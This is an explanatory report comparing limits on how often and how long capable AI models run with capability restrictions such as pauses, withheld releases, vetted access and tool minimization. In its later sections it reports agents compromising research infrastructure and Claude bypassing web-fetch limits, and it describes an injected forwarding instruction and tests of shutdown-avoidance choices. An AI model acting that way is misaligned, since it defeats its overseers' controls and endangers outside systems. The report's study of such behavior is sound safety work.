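# Limiting how often and how long highly capable AI models run

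## What limiting a model's runs means

Some people propose to make the most capable AI models safer by running them less. They would start the models less often, stop them sooner and give each task a fixed allowance of computation. In this report, rationing means deliberately limiting how many times a model runs, how long each run lasts or how much it runs in total, in order to reduce risk. AI companies already limit how much their customers can run a model, mostly for financial and hardware reasons. Many of the tools for rationing therefore exist, but that doesn't establish whether rationing makes anyone safer.

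### How a model runs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI model into development, when a company designs and trains it, and deployment, when people use it. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Rationing limits the running of models, not their training.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model's calculations. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 200 billion operations per token. Current models first write "reasoning" tokens, a sort of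 scratch work, and then an answer, so much of what they write never reaches the user. OpenAI says the scratch work can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

A simple chatbot answers and stops, while an agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this process in its developer documentation. The developer's software sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software carries out the request and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

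A run is a model's continuous work on one task, from the first instruction until the model stops or something stops it. In an example from Anthropic, the model is told to fix a program's failing tests, which are automatic checks that the code does what it should. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the faulty file and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. This time they pass, and the model reports to the user in one sentence. A bigger job can involve dozens of tool requests in a row. What the model has read and written accumulates during the run, so a late step usually involves more material than an early one.

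A trained model is software, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. The copies usually serve different people, but they can also work together on one task. In *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Anthropic describes how the engineer Jarred Sumner moved a large program called Bun from one programming language to another in eleven days. At one stage, hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file.

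### The four quantities

"Running a model less" can mean reducing any of four things: the number of runs, the length of each run, the number of copies running at once, or the total computation. The total is roughly the number of runs multiplied by their average length in tokens and by the computation per token. The number of copies running at once doesn't change this total, but it determines how quickly the computation is used.

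Two hypothetical systems use the same model. One sorts a company's e-mail, with a short run for each message. The other searches for a mathematical proof in two very long runs, one after the other. In this example, we assume that each copy produces 50 tokens a second and that every token costs the same, which slightly understates the cost of the long runs.

| | E-mail sorter | Proof searcher |
|---|---|---|
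| Number of runs | 1,000 | 2 |
| Length of each run | 10,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
| Copies running at once | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 10 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Time to finish | 33 minutes | 56 hours |

The totals match, but almost any limit would affect only one of the two systems. A per-run cap limits the tokens, time or steps of a single run. A cap of 100,000 tokens would never affect the e-mail sorter, but it would end each proof attempt after 2 percent of the work. A limit of 100 runs would leave nine tenths of the e-mail unsorted but would not affect the proof search. If only ten copies could run at once, all the e-mail would still be sorted, but it would take five and a half hours instead of half an hour. Only a total cap, which limits all the running added together, would affect both systems equally.

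So a proposal to ration AI is unclear until it specifies which quantity it limits. Total computation appeals to regulators because computing power is easy to measure and report, which Sastry and colleagues list among the properties that make it useful for policy. But someone worried about long stretches of unsupervised work will care more about the length of runs, because the proof searcher could stay within a generous limit on total computation while working alone for two days.

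### The two dangers

A limit might reduce harmful use by people. Someone might, for example, have a model write thousands of social media posts under invented names to make a fringe opinion look popular. The model does exactly as instructed, and the person is at fault. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, addresses this kind of misuse by advising them to consider allowing automated social media posting only for trusted customers.

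The other danger is that the model itself does something nobody asked for or wanted. Such accidents can happen without malice from any person or from the model. In *The Perils of Agency*, an interview study of people who build agents (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a developer at IBM said the company's cybersecurity team had flagged the developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on the computer.

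Limits affect these dangers differently. A posting campaign needs volume, so a total cap directly limits it, though many harmful requests need only one good answer. Deleting a folder takes a single command, which can fit into a short run. Other things being equal, halving the number of runs would halve the opportunities for such a command. Halving the length of each run would help to the extent that the danger is spread across the run or grows towards its end.

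### The limits now in use

Nearly all the limits developers meet today exist to control cost or manage capacity. Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can send or how many tokens they can use in a given period, are the partial exception. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company sets them "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". It also mentions preventing fraud, avoiding accidental overspending and sharing resources fairly. OpenAI says it sets them to protect against abuse, give everyone fair access and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is a malicious customer flooding the service with requests to overload it, which endangers OpenAI's computers more than the public.

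The limits are generous. On Claude Fable 5.x, its most capable line on general sale, Anthropic allows customers in the lowest standard tier 100,000 tokens of output a minute. If all the tokens in the example above were output, the e-mail sorter would need 100 minutes instead of 33. The proof searcher, at 3,000 tokens a minute, would stay far below the limit. Customers also face a monthly spending cap, which starts at $500 and rises to $200,000, though the largest customers negotiate their own terms and have no standard cap. At both companies the limits rise as a customer uses the service more, which limits meant for safety would be unlikely to do. An OpenAI customer who has bought $500 of credit in total moves automatically to a limit of $200,000 a month.

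Anthropic's lower limits for Fable look more like rationing. In that lowest tier, the Fable allowance is a quarter of what Anthropic gives for its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and in the top tier it is two fifths. Anthropic gives no reason. Either caution or scarce hardware would explain the difference, but OpenAI's limits fit scarce hardware better. In its top tier, OpenAI allows 180 million tokens a minute on Luna, its cheapest current model, and 40 million each on Astra, its strongest, and Terra, a cheaper alternative to Astra.

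OpenAI comes closest to rationing use to prevent harm in its advice to developers who build products on its models. It tells them to set a daily, weekly or monthly usage limit for each user to protect against automated, high-volume misuse, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for users who exceed it.

Reasoning-effort settings affect how much work a model does within a run. Anthropic's *Effort* setting has five levels, from "low" to "max". At lower levels, the model does less scratch work and makes fewer tool requests. Anthropic recommends the second-highest level for jobs of more than half an hour with budgets in the millions of tokens. It says the setting trades thoroughness against speed and cost, and warns that effort is "not a strict token budget", so a model on a low setting will still think at some length about a hard problem. OpenAI offers similar levels, as well as a strict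 cap on the tokens in a response, which it presents as a way to control costs. A customer who sets that cap too low can pay for the scratch work and receive no answer.

Developers can limit an agent's steps, spending or running time. Anthropic's agent kit lets them cap the steps of a run or its cost in dollars, and the dollar cap includes what any helper agents spend. In the example of the failing tests, a cap of two steps would have ended the run after the model had read the files but before it changed anything. With no cap, the run lasts until the model finishes, which can take a long time if the instruction is as open as "improve this codebase". OpenAI's kit also has a step limit, which ends the run with an error. Docker, a company that makes tools for packaging and running software, has a *Budget* feature that can stop a run at a set amount of money, tokens or working time, but it sets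 no limit by default. A step limit may only pause the work, since a user of Anthropic's kit can resume a stopped session with its whole history in place.

Researchers routinely set such limits. The experiments in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) allowed each run 70 steps and each call to the model 600 seconds, so that every run would end and the researchers could grade it. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) is one of the few cases with a security purpose. It describes a defense against resource-exhaustion attacks, in which an attacker gets an agent to use up its owner's computation. Its experiments limited each run to 100 steps and 2,100 seconds, and each tool call to 120 seconds. Even these limits protect the owner's resources, and they would do little for a third party whom the agent harmed in its first ten minutes.

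Limits on copies are rarer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a feature for large jobs that runs up to 16 agents at once by default and 1,000 in total per run, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can raise the first limit to as many as 256. An advisory warning appears when a job schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. Inventive HQ, a vendor that blogs about such tools, says the limit of 16 spares the user's own computer and the limit of 1,000 guards against a runaway loop. A runaway loop is unwanted behavior, but it usually harms the person paying for the run.

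Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each developer chose one risk that the team had tried to reduce, then listed its causes, consequences and the team's controls. Only three mentioned timeouts, which they used when an agent exceeded the expected time or budget. One would stop an agent that had gone through too many rounds. Another had the agent treat a tool as unresponsive if it took too long to answer. Lee and colleagues class timeouts as a way to recover from errors and avoid waste.

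Three developers mentioned timeouts, but some of the other products may well have had timeouts that never came up because their developers were discussing a different risk. All 35 developers also worked for one company. Still, in the same study, developers mentioned other controls far more often, and these mostly changed what the agent could do rather than how long it ran. Fifteen developers had replaced some of the agent's free choices with fixed actions or formats, and 14 had added a check on its work, often by a second model. Nine controlled which data and tools the agent could reach, and 8 narrowed the tools themselves.

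Several of those controls are forms of capability restriction, the main alternative to rationing. Capability restriction means limiting what a model can do or who can use it. For example, a company might withhold the model from the public, remove some of its tools or block certain topics. Anyone deploying a very capable model can restrict it this way, run it less, or do both. The question is whether running it less lowers the risk of harmful use and unwanted action, and whether it sacrifices less useful work than capability restriction would for the same level of safety.

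## The case for fewer and shorter runs

The case for rationing begins with arithmetic: a failure too rare to worry about in one run becomes likely over enough runs. Suppose each run has a chance p of causing serious harm, and the result of one run doesn't affect the next. One run ends safely with probability 1 − p, so n runs all end safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them causes harm is whatever remains:

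1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm is 63 percent over 100,000 runs and 9.5 percent over 10,000.

Suppose each run independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm. As long as the overall chance of harm is small, it is roughly the number of runs times the chance per run, so a tenfold cut in runs makes harm about ten times less likely. At high volumes the same cut does much less, and going from a million runs to 100,000 lowers the chance of at least one harm only from 99.995 percent to 63 percent. The expected number of harms still falls tenfold, from ten to one, which is what matters for harms that people can repair. For a catastrophe that nobody could undo, the chance of the first one matters more, and a limit has to be strict before it lowers that chance much.

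Running a model less reduces its exposure to failures that nobody has thought of, as well as those people expect. This is the main attraction of limiting runs, because a company that blocks dangerous topics or removes risky tools has to guess in advance where the danger lies.

The formula's main weakness is its assumption that runs are independent, because copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of having a defect that causes harm in almost every run. The chance of harm is then about 1 percent whether the model runs ten times or ten million times. Fewer runs would still limit the damage done before somebody noticed the defect. The formula also gives every run the same probability of harm, p, although tasks differ widely in how dangerous they are.

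### Cutting a long run into short ones

The formula accounts for the number of runs but not their length. Length can be included by using the hazard rate, which is the chance of a harmful event per unit of run length, given that none has happened yet in that run. Adding up the hazard rate over a whole run gives the total hazard, H. The chance of harm is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. When H is small, this chance is close to H. For example, a total hazard of 0.1 means a 9.5 percent chance of harm.

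If someone splits a run of length T into k runs of length T/k, and the hazard rate resets at the start of each, the effect depends on how the rate changes with time.

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, every minute is equally dangerous, so splitting a long run into shorter ones doesn't change the total hazard. One run of length T has a total hazard of λT. Each of k runs of length T/k has a hazard of λT/k, and together they also add up to λT.

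If the hazard rate grows in proportion to time, it equals a × t after t hours, where a is a constant. On a graph, this is a straight line rising from zero, and the total hazard of a run lasting T hours is the area of the triangle beneath it, aT²/2. A run lasting T/k hours has a total hazard of a(T/k)²/2, or aT²/(2k²). Together, k such runs have a total hazard of aT²/(2k), which is the original total divided by k. The total is lower because each short run ends before the rate reaches the high values of a long run's later hours.

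If the hazard rate falls as a run goes on, splitting one run of length T into k runs of length T/k increases the total hazard. The rate is highest in the first T/k of the long run, so that stretch contributes more than 1/k of the run's total hazard. Each short run repeats that stretch, so the k short runs together carry more hazard than the original. For example, if the rate falls as 1/√t, the total hazard of a run of length T is proportional to √T. The total for the k short runs is then proportional to k × √(T/k), which is √k times as much as before.

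Take a ten-hour run with a total hazard of 0.1, cut into ten runs of one hour:

| How the hazard rate changes | Total hazard after cutting | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.01 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Falls as 1/√t | 0.32 | 9.5% | 27% |

An agent might drift from its instructions as material accumulates in its context, which would make accidents more likely late in a run. But if most accidents come from misunderstanding the job at the outset, the first minutes would be the riskiest. Only measurements of real agents can show which pattern holds.

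The calculation also assumes that splitting the work adds no running time and that the hazard rate resets with each run. If each short run has to reread files, and this adds 20 percent to the total running time, then splitting the work raises the total hazard by 20 percent when the hazard rate is constant. A new run that inherits the last run's notes may also inherit its mistakes, in which case the hazard rate doesn't fully reset. But every break gives a person a chance to check the work.

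A cap that ends the work, rather than splitting it into shorter runs, lowers the total hazard whatever the pattern. Stopping at the halfway point removes half of the hazard if the rate is constant, three quarters if it grows in proportion to time, and 29 percent if it falls as 1/√t. But the task is then unfinished. If the user starts a new run to complete it, the work has been split after all, and the effect on total hazard again depends on how the rate changes during a run.

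### Estimating how rare a failure is

All of these calculations depend on a failure rate, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare. A thousand runs without a harmful event rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the rate in the opening example.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query the model usually refuses might get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, they calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers.

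The researchers then found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst query's probability of producing harm by about the same factor, where the worst query is the one most likely to produce harm. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries, or about 1 in 460, and doing so once more gives 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or about 1 in 60. The researchers fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in their test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

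The researchers estimated the chance of at least one harmful answer by multiplying together each query's chance of ending safely and subtracting the result from one. This is the exposure formula with a different probability for each query.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The average error across those sizes was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than tenfold. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent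 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones.

The overall chance of a harmful answer could be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. This matters especially for rationing, because a company that checked queries one by one might find no dangerous ones and still face a substantial risk from the volume of use.

The second set of experiments involved no attacker. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, such as health assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small test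 had raised that probability above one half.

These results support the idea that rare failures appear at high volume, but they come from single answers by models that are two years old, not from long runs with tools. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while companies handle billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that queries in real use resemble those in the test, and attackers who adapt to a model's defenses would soon make that assumption false.

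Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live use, to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Combining that forecast with the exposure formula could produce a quota based on safety. A company that accepted a 1 percent chance of serious harm and estimated p at 1 in 100,000 could allow about 1,000 runs. But if that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right quota could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 runs.

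### A legal limit on speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants governments to limit the running of models by law. In *How to not build AGI*, part of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes two limits measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The first caps the total computation behind any model output, including the model's training, at 10²⁷ FLOP. The second caps a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report models that reached a hundredth of either limit. The law outlined in the essay's *Appendixes* would prohibit anything above the limits until an international agreement raised them.

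Aguirre's main aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because he believes nobody could control it. A worldwide ban needs a definition that is hard to dispute, and he thinks computation provides one. He calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, but inspectors can measure it. Software is easy to copy and carry across borders, while advanced chips are scarce, expensive and made by a handful of companies. Governments could therefore check compliance through those companies without watching everyone who owns a computer. Aguirre would limit running as well as training because the most capable systems use huge amounts of computation for both.

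The second limit, 10²⁰ operations per second, would allow a million copies of a model to work at once if the model uses a trillion parameters for each token and each copy runs at 50 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10¹² operations, so the limit allows 50 million tokens per second across all copies.

The true number of copies would be lower, because Aguirre counts roughly the full speed of the computers running the model, and chips rarely reach full speed when they generate text. At a fifth of full speed, the computers would run 200,000 copies. Aguirre roughly estimates that the limit corresponds to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $500 million worth of the newer B200s.

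This limit is very loose when judged by the exposure formula. A system that spent all 50 million tokens per second on runs of 10,000 tokens, like those of the e-mail sorter, could complete 5,000 runs a second, or 432 million a day. If 1 in 100,000 runs caused serious harm, that would happen more than 4,000 times a day. The limit might stop a single system from growing without bound, but it would do almost nothing about ordinary accidents and misuse.

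A single large project could reach the first limit sooner. A system that devoted its full permitted speed to one problem would use 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, even before counting its training. However, the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the system's input. In effect, Aguirre would limit how much computation can build on itself without human involvement, which addresses a concern similar to the one about long unsupervised runs.

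Aguirre acknowledges that unless the limits are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For such systems he relies mainly on safety rules and on strict legal liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was not careless. He also expects better algorithms to weaken the limits, citing a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a limit would have to drop about sixteenfold in three years to stay equally strict.

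Aguirre also describes a finer control, which he calls metered inference. A chip would run a model only for a licensed amount of time, tokens or operations, and would then need new permission. If each allowance were small, a regulator could turn a model off by withholding the next one. If governments could enforce metering, it would come much closer to rationing individual runs than a limit of 50 million tokens a second would.

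### Scarcity as a buffer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that very capable models may be scarce at first, even without a law limiting their use. His argument starts with the chips a company uses to train a model, which can run a great many copies of it once training ends. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the number in the millions. If the model's ability comes mainly from training, the company can put all those copies to work immediately.

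But a company can also make a model more capable by having it use more computation on each task. If every task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks, so the model's initial effect on the world is much smaller, even though its best work is just as good.

Ord illustrated the cost in a conversation with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. GPT-3 took roughly 100 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much as GPT-3. Ord imagined that AI would transform society after two more steps of that size. If the gains came entirely from extra computation during use, each use would cost 10,000 times as much. A system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and hardly any employer would replace a worker with it.

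The price would then fall, perhaps to $5,000 an hour, then $2,000 and $1,000, with new customers joining at each stage. People would encounter the technology gradually, and researchers willing to pay could study it years before it was common. Ord suggested that even at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly could be worth the money. Wiblin added that there might be too little computing power in the world for a hostile model to run the copies it would need for a rebellion.

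Ord describes the effects of high prices and does not propose a quota. But if scarcity reduces the impact of a powerful model's arrival, a company could get some of the same benefits by rationing a model that is cheap to run. These include time to study the model while few copies are running.

It is uncertain how long high costs will limit the use of these systems. Wiblin guessed that costs fall a little less than tenfold each year. At that rate, a system that cost $10,000 an hour would cost about $10 after three or four years. Ord cautioned that the savings will eventually run out, though nobody knows when. A ration on use would still apply as prices fell, but it would raise the same problem of unequal access. Rich customers, governments and the AI companies could get powerful help long before anyone else. Ord was most worried about companies and governments using such systems out of public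 view.

Ord also describes how the buffer could disappear. A company can use the extra computation during training, by having a model spend a lot of computation on problems and then training a new model to reach the same answers with less. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating these two steps. It reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, far above the best human players, and still reached 3,055 without any search, roughly the level of a human professional. If language models improve in the same way, a new model could have much of the ability that first required heavy computation while using far less. A ration that applied only to customers would not prevent this, because the heavy computation would take place inside the company.

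High prices have not so far produced the scarcity in Ord's example, so anyone who wants a period of scarcity for models like OpenAI's will have to impose it. OpenAI says its automated "research intern" can now do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a researcher at the 90th percentile of use used just over $7,000 of tokens a day, which would buy less than an hour at Ord's price of $10,000 an hour.

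### What a laboratory would lose

The obvious objection is that a company that rationed its own models could fall behind its competitors, since AI companies now use them for much of their research. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that use by top researchers reached $23,000 a day, and that agents completed 46 percent of multi-hour research tasks without help. A tenfold cut in use would take away a lot of useful work.

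Still, this level of use is very new. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, a quarter of the November figure. A company that cut its use by three quarters would return to its level of about three months earlier, when its researchers already relied on agents every day. That would be a real loss, but a much smaller one than going back to doing everything by hand.

The loss would grow if the ration stayed fixed. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that use had recently been growing at that rate. If it kept doubling monthly for three months, a ration set at today's level would cover only about an eighth of what researchers would otherwise use.

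It is harder to say how much research a company would lose. The evaluator METR (2026) finds it credible that AI is speeding up improvements in algorithms, but says it is hard to tell by how much. Spending doesn't measure what research produces. Researchers would also presumably give up their least valuable runs first, so a 50 percent cut in running should reduce the benefit by less than 50 percent.

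Limiting how long models run may disrupt work less than limiting how often they run. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many long tasks therefore already include a point when a person looks at the work, and a per-run cap could require the model to stop there.

OpenAI has also restricted its own models. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it moved Astra, its strongest model, into more secure research environments because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next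 week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models.

Because the chips ran other models instead of sitting idle, the downside of limiting one model seems smaller, but such a limit can easily fail to reduce the total amount of running. The switch is a gain if the other models are much safer. If they are nearly as dangerous, most of the risk remains, and only a total cap across all models would reduce it. The figures cover training experiments, though, and researchers might find it harder to replace a strong model in their daily work.

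Whether rationing is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible harm. With p at 1 in 100,000, a harm that would cost $1 billion adds an expected $10,000 to the cost of every run. A run that used $100 of tokens would have to produce more than $10,000 of value to be worthwhile. If the worst likely harm were $1 million, the expected cost would be only $10 a run, and rationing would probably destroy more value than it saved. The company running the model would weigh the benefits and harms differently from everyone else, because it keeps most of the benefit of each run while much of the harm would fall on other people. A company's refusal to ration is therefore weak evidence that rationing would destroy more value than it saved.

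## The case for restricting capability instead

Rationing rests on the assumption that danger adds up with use. People who would rather restrict what a model can do, or who can use it, reply that the worst misuse may need only one short run. In Anthropic's tests, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a program that exploits an already disclosed security flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A one-hour cap on each run would not have interrupted the work. An attacker can also copy and reuse the finished program without going back to the model.

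The exposure formula leads to the same conclusion when the user is an attacker. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task half the time. Ten independent attempts give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success, but limiting the attacker to one attempt still leaves a 50 percent chance. The limit also burdens the wrong people, because an attacker will use the one attempt for the attack while honest users go without ordinary help.

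A fixed limit on tokens may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used far fewer output tokens than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much better at exploiting 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages.

A capability restriction lowers the chance that each run causes harm, instead of lowering the number of runs. AI companies used at least five kinds of restriction in 2026.

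### Pausing training

Nobody can steal a model that was never trained, or use it in an attack. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the general case for slowing AI development when safety requires it. Safety research takes time, and if more powerful models arrive before that research is ready, people could permanently lose control of them. Carlsmith thinks anyone who finds such scenarios realistic should want an effective way to slow development.

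Carlsmith answers the usual objection, that rivals would keep going, with a hypothetical race between two countries. The risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable without outside enforcement. Carlsmith doesn't claim that real governments see the odds this way, and he worries that international restraint would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states.

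OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning last summer was part of a broader stop. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what else could resume. OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, after adding new security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Anthropic also paused some training, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

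A pause in training does nothing about models that customers already use. Outsiders also have to trust the company to keep to the pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's decision as a substantial step but saw no way to verify its impact. Competition also makes such promises hard to keep. Anthropic had once pledged to pause under similar conditions but withdrew the pledge in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Anthropic argued that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals raced ahead.

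### Withholding release

A company can also finish a model and decline to sell it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a consortium of technology companies. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

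After a two-month wait for the public, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later, it suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, because of a US export-control order. It restored worldwide access to Fable about two weeks after that (Fortune, 2026). A company can withdraw a model this fast only if customers use it over the internet, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

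Companies can also withhold what a model discovers. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement published on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies will not publish their methods and plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027.

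Rationing would do little about a discovery like this once someone had made it, because people would still know about the mathematical weakness however much later runs were limited. Withholding the model from customers didn't prevent the discovery either, since it happened inside the companies, but it did mean that the first people to learn of the weakness wanted it fixed.

### Access for vetted users

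The main argument for choosing users carefully is that the same skill that helps a criminal break into software also helps the software's owner repair it. Rationing use would slow both equally, while vetting can give the owner access and deny it to the criminal. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its program for the Mythos models, to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply through separate verification programs. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor use for safety.

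OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to give access to its advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

Vetting fails when an approved user lets in someone else. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. They reportedly used it regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later.

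The exposure formula applies to approved organizations as well as to runs. If each of 150 organizations independently had a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider gain access, the chance of at least one leak would be 78 percent. Vetting therefore works best when few organizations are approved, but a shorter list also excludes a larger number of honest users.

### Removing tools and internet access

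*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what led to this. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Each of these actions could fit into a short run, but none is possible without live web access.

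Closing every route is difficult. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, a misconfigured test environment run by another company gave a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, an AI system that sorts activity into safe and suspicious, built to catch such cases. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries to break out of a test, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's review of recent tests also found several misconfigurations that models had used, although this compromised no outside system.

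A more precise approach is to give an agent only the tools that its next step needs. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested this as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An agent summarizing an e-mail might find an instruction in it to forward the whole thread to a stranger, then delete it. If the agent has tools for forwarding and deleting, only its judgment prevents the attack.

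Iyer and Babu's system labels every tool as low, medium or high risk. Reading a file is low risk, moving it is medium, and deleting it is high. At each step, the system looks for the shortest chain of tools that leads to the goal, with a penalty for risky ones, and shows the agent only the tools it needs next. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step has established a particular fact. For example, the e-mail tool appears only after the system has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can establish the fact, the system asks a person for help.

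The researchers built a simulated office with 100 tools for calendars, e-mail and files. They wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool would look useful too early, and attacked each task with three differently worded instructions, for 240 attacks on each method. In the main test, a simple program replaced the language model. It followed every hidden instruction for which it had the tool, so it was as vulnerable to these attacks as an agent could be.

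| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools visible at each step | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% |
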